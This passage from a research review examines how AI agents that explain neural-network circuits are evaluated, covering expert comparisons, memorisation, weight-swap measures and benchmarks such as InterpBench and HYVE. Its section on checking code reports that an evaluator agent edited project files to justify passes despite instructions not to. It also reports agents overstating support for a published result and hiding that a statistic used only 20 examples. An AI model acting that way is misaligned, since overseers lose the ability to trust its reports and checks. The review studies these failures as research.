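| Greater-than ("from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms ("Chief Executive Officer", then "CE") | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colour of a listed object | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of a named box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The first row has 18 heads instead of 26 because the comparison leaves out the backup name movers.

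A judge, GPT-5, read each automated description and matched it to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matched to the right published group. *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the description of each group that the system formed:

```
accuracy = average, over the system's groups, of

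           members whose published role is the one the judge chose
           -------------------------------------------------------
                       all members of the group
```

To compute *component assignment accuracy*, a program pairs the system's groups with the published groups, one to one, in the way that gives the most overlap, then calculates the share of components that fall in paired groups. This measure doesn't use the wording or the judge.

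Suppose the experts put heads 1, 2 and 3 in one group and heads 4 and 5 in another, while the agent puts heads 1 and 2 in one group and heads 3, 4 and 5 in another. If the judge matches both descriptions as well as it can, the cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 83%, and the assignment accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. If the agent had instead put each head in its own group with a correct description, cluster functionality accuracy would rise to 100% but assignment accuracy would fall to 40%, so a system can't do well on both just by splitting the circuit into tiny groups.

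Both systems came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them, and the agent did about as well as the baseline. Scores varied considerably between runs.

Some of the tasks are easier than they look. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all four feed-forward layers and the other contains all eight attention heads, so sorting the components by type is enough to reproduce the experts' grouping.

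The judging was also lenient, because the judge always had to pick one of the published roles. In its full report on head 9.9, the agent wrote that the head carries structural information and not the identity of a name, since patching did not transfer specific names. This contradicts the central claim about name movers, that they copy names. But "name mover" is clearly the closest of the six published roles to the agent's description, so the judge could still count the description as correct.

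In experiments on two subject models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues showed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that a language model's scores for feature descriptions can reflect how researchers set up the scoring as well as the feature itself.

### When the human label is doubtful

The agent's explanation can differ from the published one without being wrong. The literature describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages from the Pile and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

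The 150 passages were general text, while the published label came from sentences about people giving things to each other, so the passages don't settle what the head does in the original task. The head may reliably attend to the previous token in those sentences and do other things elsewhere. But "previous-token head" sounds like a general description of the head, and it is wrong more often than not when used that way.

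The box task provides stronger evidence. Each prompt lists the object in each box, followed by a question about what one box contains. The published analysis labels 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the correct object and copy it into the answer. In the new study, eight researchers, four of whom had co-written that analysis, tested all 40 heads on 500 examples. The table gives the results for five of the heads.

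| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching helps the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the correct object at least half the time. Heads 15.5 and 18.3 mostly fit the label, but head 24.5 promotes a wrong object in two-thirds of cases, so an agent that described it accurately would probably lose a point.

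The last column gives the share of examples in which replacing the head's output with one from another prompt raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1%. Such increases should be rare for a head that supports the right answer. The share was at most 18% for each of the 40 heads, so this test is weaker evidence against the label than the attention test.

Experts may also be worse than language models at writing descriptions that score well. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post about describing sparse autoencoder features, reports that an agent scored as well as Delphi, a tool that writes descriptions from examples without running experiments. Human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. Either the experts' descriptions were worse, or the scoring is biased toward the way language models write.

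### Matching conclusions without comparing the research

Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses a key advantage over the baseline, which relies only on the initial results. The accuracy measures compare only the final descriptions, so a lucky guess by the baseline can score as well as a description the agent reached through well-designed experiments.

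This is a fair criticism of the measures, but the tie could also mean that the experiments contributed little. The agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts, which may already have been enough to choose among a handful of published roles. If so, further experiments could only improve details that the judge does not score, such as whether head 9.9 responds to people but not to companies. A test on new sentences would show whether such details are correct and whether the agent's descriptions predict the head's behaviour better than the baseline's.

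### Reciting the circuit from memory

The published analyses are on the internet, so the language models may have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It named the paper and listed heads by number. Its printed answer assigns the right role to 16 of the 18 heads in the comparison, and its main error is adding two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but it attributed the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

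Claude, the model behind both the agent and the baseline, could recite most of the published account, but nothing in the agent's ordinary behaviour made this obvious. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, although the baseline once called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the account perfectly despite this knowledge, so an imperfect score is not evidence that a model is working without prior knowledge.

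A model can also guess an answer it doesn't remember. Claude wrote that it did not recognise the circuit for the box task, but proposed that some heads link each object to its box, others identify the box in question, and later ones retrieve the object. This broadly matches the published analysis. Researchers have studied only a small number of circuits in detail, and copying heads and induction heads appear in many of them, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

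To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result
```

The systems received the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. Their accuracy changed little until α reached about 0.7, then dropped sharply for both systems, and the pattern was similar with different random seeds. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance, because α should not affect accuracy if the systems were relying only on memory.

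The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. The models may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. For example, if a head gives 80% of its attention to the recipient's name, then at α = 0.7 the name still gets about 25%, while the shuffling gives about 56% to an arbitrary token. In a single prompt, the arbitrary token looks more important. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the false peak moves while the smaller peak stays on the recipient, so someone comparing ten prompts could still identify the pattern.

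The sharp drop also has more than one explanation. At high values of α, the results are false rather than missing, and the agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that follows this instruction will give wrong answers when the results are wrong, even if it has memorized the right ones. A model can also combine memory with evidence. Someone who already knows the six published roles needs only a little evidence to choose between them, while someone who doesn't has to come up with the roles first. The noise experiment can't measure how much the models benefited from this kind of prior knowledge.

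Mislabelling the heads would more cleanly separate reliance on evidence from reliance on memory. One could show the agent the results for head 9.9 but tell it that they came from a head with a different published role. If its description matched the label rather than the results, it would be relying on memory instead of evidence.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swap the query-key weights of two heads and record how much the next-token probabilities change, then do the same for the output-value weights. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes:

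```
distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × ( √JSD_QK + √JSD_OV )
```

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Hayes and colleagues used to compare attention maps. Here it measures how much the model's predictions change after a swap, averaged over 40 examples of the task.

Testing both the query-key and output-value weights matters for heads such as the name movers and negative name movers, which a comparison of attention maps alone would group together. These heads attend to the same names, so swapping their query-key weights should change little. But they write in opposite directions, so swapping their output-value weights should have a large effect.

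The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group:

```
silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)
```

A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.3 from the next one scores 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows scores averaged over all the heads in each circuit. For the two automated systems, it includes both the mean over their runs and the best run. The greater-than task is missing because all its heads belong to a single group.

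| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

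The experts' groupings always scored higher than the random ones, which suggests that the measure detects something real. But they never scored above 0.21, where the maximum is 1. On the coloured objects task they scored almost zero, so either the published groups there do not consist of interchangeable heads or the measure doesn't work well for that circuit. The automated groupings scored close to zero on average. Their best runs scored higher than the experts' groupings on three of the five tasks, although picking the best of many runs favours the automated systems.

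Part of the systems' lead over the random groupings may come from position information that the systems were given. The systems grouped the heads at each token position separately, so they could never mix heads from different positions. The random groupings matched the systems' group sizes, but if they ignored position, they would have mixed heads from different positions.

Haklay and colleagues then checked whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed better with the experts. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the groupings in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

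| Task | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.739 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | 0.506 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | 0.378 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | 0.318 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | 0.034 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.739 means that the two measures order about 87% of pairs of groupings the same way. For Pythia the figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. One possible reason is that four of the seven published groups in Pythia contain only one head, so they provide no evidence about whether the members of a group are interchangeable. The p-values are probably too small in general, because each batch of five groupings came from the same set of descriptions and the groupings were therefore not independent.

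The measure could help choose the best of several runs without an expert. But it tests only the grouping, and a coherent group of heads can still have a completely false description. It may also fail to match two heads that do the same job in different layers, if each has weights adapted to the form information takes in its layer. Conversely, two heads that hardly affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

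### Checking the code and the evidence

Another approach judges an explanation by the research behind it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The evaluator reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce its results. It also tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten were an AI agent's attempts to replicate published work, ten were an agent's answers to open questions, and ten were repositories by human researchers.

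In one replication, the agent reported that its result "strongly supports" the published account of the indirect-object circuit. The circuit it tested kept −4.2% of the model's original lead for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87%. A judge that compared only conclusions would have counted this replication as a success, because the agent endorsed the published conclusion. Bai and colleagues suspect that such errors come from memorised work.

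Other projects had similar problems. In a replication of the acronym study, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72. In a project about unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. One human-written repository had problems too, as it lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments.

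Three human experts assessed the same projects with the same checklists. The evaluator agreed with them on more than 80% of the judgements. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found, and 51 that they had missed. The 20 failures that only the experts found often took a broader view to detect. In one case, an agent had presented an effect of 0.13 as an average over a whole task when it came from a single part of the task.

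Some of the 51 additional failures may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false ones. The experts rated the evaluator's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were co-authors, only one of them assessed each project, and they rated only one of the three runs. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to edit them, so the researchers had to restrict its access.

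Checking the evidence also can't establish that an explanation is right, because a project with working code and honestly reported statistics can still attribute a head's behaviour to the wrong cause.

### What a sound comparison with experts would need

A comparison that avoids these problems would use circuits that were unpublished when the explainer model and the judge were trained. It would also include a run in which the explainer model predicts the roles from the example prompts alone. The improvement over that run would show how much the experiments contributed.

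Several experts would have to analyse each circuit independently, with the same list of components and the same tools as the agent. Researchers could then score each expert against the others the same way they score the agent. If two experts agreed on only 70% of the heads, an agent that agreed with each of them on 70% would be doing as well as a human. If the agent were compared with only a single published account, the other 30% would look like its errors.

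The measure of agreement should also correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard choice, is

```
κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)
    / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

In the box task, where 40 of the 64 labels are "value fetcher", two people who assigned labels at random in the published proportions would agree 45% of the time. In the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they would agree 18% of the time. An observed agreement of 70% would therefore give a kappa of 0.45 in the box task and 0.63 in the indirect-object task.

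The judge should be able to answer that a description matches none of the expert accounts, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Where the agent and the experts disagree, a new experiment can often decide between them. For example, the agent claims that head 9.9 does not carry the identity of a name. If so, transferring the head's output from a sentence about other people should not make their names more likely, whereas the published account predicts that it will. Researchers could test this on hundreds of sentences without judging which description sounds better.

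In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to explanations of a model's behaviour. Agents had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's response. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that read only the transcript. A comparison with published explanations could not have shown this, because the behaviours were new and had no published explanation.

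Even several experts who agree can share a mistake, which is why some researchers test explainer models on circuits whose workings they already know.

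## Automated explanations tested on circuits whose workings are known

When researchers build a circuit themselves, they know what each part does, so they can grade an explanation against the design instead of another person's analysis. An explainer model is also less likely to know the answer already than it is with a published circuit. Haklay and colleagues found, for example, that Claude could recite most of the published indirect-object circuit.

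### Functions and circuits with an answer key

An early test of this kind used functions instead of circuits. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions that an agent could run on any input but not inspect. One maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The best agent of the time, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found the general rule but missed a local exception, such as the one for South America.

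The agents also tended to begin with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", from which they could learn nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. When the GPT-4 agent was given ten words to start with, two of them relevant, its success at naming a function's topic rose from 56% to 89%. But GPT-4 also scored 89% when it saw only those ten words and ran no experiments. Experiments helped more with functions like the one for capitals, where they raised success from 74% to 92%.

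These functions have no internal parts to explain. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers whose circuits are known. Nearly all of them start as RASP programs compiled with Tracr. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, so the researchers assign each step of the program to particular heads and feed-forward layers in a new transformer, then train it to work the same way.

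One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In simplified form:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
previous = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

For "c x a", `is_x` is 0, 1, 0 and the output is 0, ½, ⅓. In the trained transformer, the first feed-forward layer has to compute `is_x`, and head 1.2 has to average it over the text so far.

To enforce this division of labour, Gupta and colleagues swap internal values between inputs during training. For example, they might run the model on "c x a" but replace the output of the first feed-forward layer with the one from "x x c". The compiled model would then average 1, 1, 0 and output 1, 1, ⅔, so training pushes the new model to give the same output. They also swap the outputs of components outside the circuit, which should not change the answer. When they left out these swaps, components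 outside the circuit ended up influencing the answer.

The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. However, when Gupta and colleagues replaced values with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though replacing values with zeros is also known to be an unreliable test. The training also doesn't directly constrain attention maps, so a trained head could have the right effect with a different attention pattern from the compiled one, as happened in the bracket-matching transformers.

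### Five tags and a baseline

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned 84 of these transformers into *AgenticInterpBench*, a benchmark for explainer models. They left out the indirect-object circuits because of the risk of memorisation. The benchmark has 163 components, of which only 43 are attention heads. An agent receives the list of components in a circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It has to tag and briefly describe each component, then identify the task the whole model performs.

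| Tag | What the component does | Kind of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | Feed-forward layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | Feed-forward layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property of a token | Feed-forward layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
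| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Someone could guess 104 of the 163 tags (64%) correctly without running any experiments, by calling every feed-forward layer a mapper and every head an aggregator.

### One circuit from observation to description

Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, examines one component at a time. It first writes and runs code to observe the component, for example by recording its activations or attention pattern. It then proposes a hypothesis about the component's role and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to a limit of three. It sees the five tags only after it has examined every component, so they can't shape its hypotheses.

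For the running-fraction model, the agent (here using Claude Sonnet 4.6) started with the feed-forward layer. The layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of each other, so the agent concluded that the layer detects "x". To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an "x" with the output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The model's answers shifted almost as much as they would have if the letter itself had changed (0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete shift). The agent correctly tagged the layer as an indicator.

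The attention head was harder, and HYVE's description of it got half marks. HYVE correctly said that the head collects the "x" signals from earlier positions and turns them into a running fraction. But it added that the head attends preferentially to positions with an "x", whereas in the answer key it attends equally to all positions. The difference matters because giving "x" twice the weight of other letters would change the average for "c x a" from ⅓ to ½.

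HYVE's validation plan for this head was to replace the head's output with an average and check how the model's answers changed on texts with different fractions of "x". This would show that the head matters to the fraction, but it could not have exposed the error, because the result would be much the same whether attention was equal or uneven. A better test would have been to force the head to attend equally and check whether the answers stayed the same.

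None of this stopped the agent from describing the whole task correctly, as computing the proportion of tokens so far that are "x".

### Scores for four explainer models

The table gives HYVE's average scores with four explainer models. Each description of a component scores 0, ½ or 1.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
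| Description of components | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The best tag score is only modestly above the 64% baseline, and Qwen's is barely above it. The component descriptions are a better measure of whether an agent has understood a circuit, and no explainer model scored above 0.59 on them.

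The task scores are higher partly because an agent can often guess the task from the five examples. HYVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with what it has found inside the model.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the descriptions, and the lower of their two grades counted. Both were also among the four explainers being graded, but they ranked the explainers in the same order on task descriptions and in nearly the same order on component descriptions. Two people who didn't know which model had written each description graded a sample of 68 component descriptions and 40 task descriptions. Agreement between the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83 for components and 0.96 for tasks. Agreement between the people and the language models was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks, so the grading seems reliable.

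### What observing and testing contribute

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without its observation stage, and without its validation stage.

| Explainer model | Components: full | No observation | No validation | Task: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
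| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Both stages help with the task description, but validation improves the component descriptions by at most 0.07. Most of an explanation's quality is therefore already present in the first hypothesis. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct explanation needs a causal test before anyone accepts it. That is reasonable only if explanations that pass the test are more likely to be right. This could be checked by comparing how often the hypotheses that HYVE marked as supported were right with how often those it left unresolved were.

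Without instructions to run causal tests, an agent may skip them. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same explainer model and information as HYVE on 31 of the circuits, but did not prescribe a method. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. HYVE did better on the components, but the two tied at 77% on the task description, so a score based on the task alone would not have shown the difference in how they worked.

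### Where the explanations break down

To find the weak stage, Khan and colleagues looked closely at 17 components. One of the researchers judged whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. For each of the three stronger explainer models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully and one followed partly. Only seven of Qwen's hypotheses followed fully. The rest usually fell short because Qwen added details that its observations didn't support.

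A hypothesis can fit an observation and still be wrong, so the validation stage has to catch such errors. Two people rated each model's planned tests from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The raters agreed much less on these scores (kappa of 0.37) than on those for the descriptions, so small differences between models mean little.

One weak plan concerned a feed-forward layer that detects spam keywords. The hypothesis was that the layer detects spam patterns by gathering information from earlier tokens. The agent planned to alter the layer's output at the spam words, switch off one of its neurons and check whether the model's performance dropped. This plan didn't test the claim about earlier tokens. A drop in performance also wouldn't have favored this hypothesis over any other, because every component on the agent's list was already known to matter to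 the task.

Good plans often failed because of coding errors. Typical errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and positions off by one because of the start-of-text marker. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed, and it left the most hypotheses unresolved among the three stronger models. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were less decisive.

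Khan and colleagues conclude that validation is the main bottleneck. The trials without validation are consistent with this, since a validation stage that seldom runs a decisive test can't correct many wrong hypotheses.

The result of a test can also depend on which replacement values an agent chooses. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They scored each circuit by how closely the model's output probabilities stayed the same when they replaced everything outside it, and checked how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on new prompts. For the greater-than task, the score favoured the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. On ten of the InterpBench models, that share ranged from 0.7% to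 16.3% with values from other prompts, and reached 70% with zeros.

The check on new prompts also used replacement values from other prompts, so the figures for replacement with zeros partly reflect disagreement between the two kinds of intervention. Geng and colleagues also scored whole circuits rather than descriptions of single components. Still, HYVE's explainer models chose their own interventions, and a badly chosen one could make a false hypothesis look supported.

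### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

To test HYVE on a model not built for the purpose, Khan and colleagues used the way Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues had found in *All for One* (2025) that this addition needs little communication between tokens. In nearly the first half of the model's 32 layers, they replaced each token's internal state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. They then let the last token collect information from the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, and had it finish the sum without further information from them. The modified model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

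Khan and colleagues selected ten components and worked out their roles with interventions on 99 sums, all of which the full model solved.

| Component | Role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the last token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% |
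| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | 100% |
| Feed-forward layer 20 | Helps compute the sum without writing the answer directly | 74% |
| Feed-forward layers 29 and 31 | Seem to write the answer but aren't needed | 99–100% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Seem to write the answer but aren't needed | 100% |

Three people graded the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

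Causal tests improved Claude's explanation of head 16.1. Claude saw that the head attended mainly to the third number and first proposed that it was a main carrier of that number. Removing the head had no effect, which refuted this hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31. Accuracy was much lower than with only those two removed. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, also removing head 16.1 lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

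Gemini often mistook signs of the answer in a head's output for evidence that the head helped compute it. The model was just as accurate without head 28.18, even though the logit lens put the correct sum among that head's top three words for 45% of the prompts. The head gave 45% of its attention to the marker that opens the text and only 10% to the three numbers. By layer 28, the last token may already hold the sum, so a head can write something related to the sum without having helped to compute it.

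The evidence that these late components are unimportant is weaker than the evidence for the heads that carry the numbers. Head 16.1 also looked unnecessary until its partners were removed, and the late components might back each other up in the same way. The answer key is again a human analysis, but the explainer models are very unlikely to have memorised it, because Mamidanna and colleagues' paper came out after the models' reported training cut-offs and did not assign these roles.

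### Built circuits and learned ones

One objection to the benchmark is that its built circuits are much smaller and tidier than learned ones. The built circuits have fewer than two components on average, and each model does only one task. Training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, which removes the kind of backup that made head 16.1 hard to explain. Every component on the list has a role in the design, so an agent never has to conclude that one is unnecessary, which was the right conclusion for four of the ten components in Llama.

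Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are very small and suggest treating them as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large language model. But the built circuits weren't easier than Llama for every model. If a partly correct description counts as half, Claude scored 0.90 on Llama, GPT-5.4 0.75 and Gemini 0.20. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better than on the built circuits, while Gemini went from the highest description score to by far the lowest. The graders were different and there were only ten components, but a good score on built circuits evidently doesn't guarantee a good one on a learned circuit.

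This may be partly because addition is a familiar task and two of the main heads give around 90% or more of their attention to a single number. A small transformer trained to imitate an arbitrary program may offer fewer clues. Adding backups and unnecessary components to the built circuits would make them a better test of the mistakes Gemini made.

### Newer models and related tasks

The four explainer models are now several generations old. Crashing code is probably the most outdated of their problems, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have translated whole Breakout networks into Python without an error. Newer systems also check their own experiments more thoroughly than HYVE does. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 a library of 32 methods. A separate agent checks that the reported results come from completed experiments, then repeats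 supported findings with other methods, data or models. The system reproduced experiments from 16 papers more reliably than Claude Code did.

It also searched Pythia-1B for heads that deal with beliefs. Removing one head cut the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes from 86% to 34%. Removing three other heads cut its accuracy from 78% to 21% at stating a fact when someone else believed otherwise, but raised its accuracy at reporting that person's belief to 100%. These opposite effects are better evidence of separate roles than a single drop in performance would be, but there is no known correct account of what the heads do to check this against.

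*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on a related task with reference answers. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, an agent had to search 131,072 autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represents it. The agent wrote test sentences and checked which features they activated. The best agent, Kimi K3, averaged 92.9 on a scale where 100 means that a feature perfectly separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Features chosen by experts averaged 98.9.

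The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues strengthened the chosen feature inside the model and measured how much more the concept appeared in its output. The best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. This gap is partly due to the set-up, because the agents could see only activations during their search and could not test a feature's effect. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features already known to steer the model.

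Claude Opus 5 made other errors even though it had the tools to avoid them. In its search for a Portuguese feature, it sensibly tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then submitted a feature that had scored 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one. It correctly rejected a feature for cats, though, after finding that it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" (44.0) than to a sentence about a real cat (32.9).
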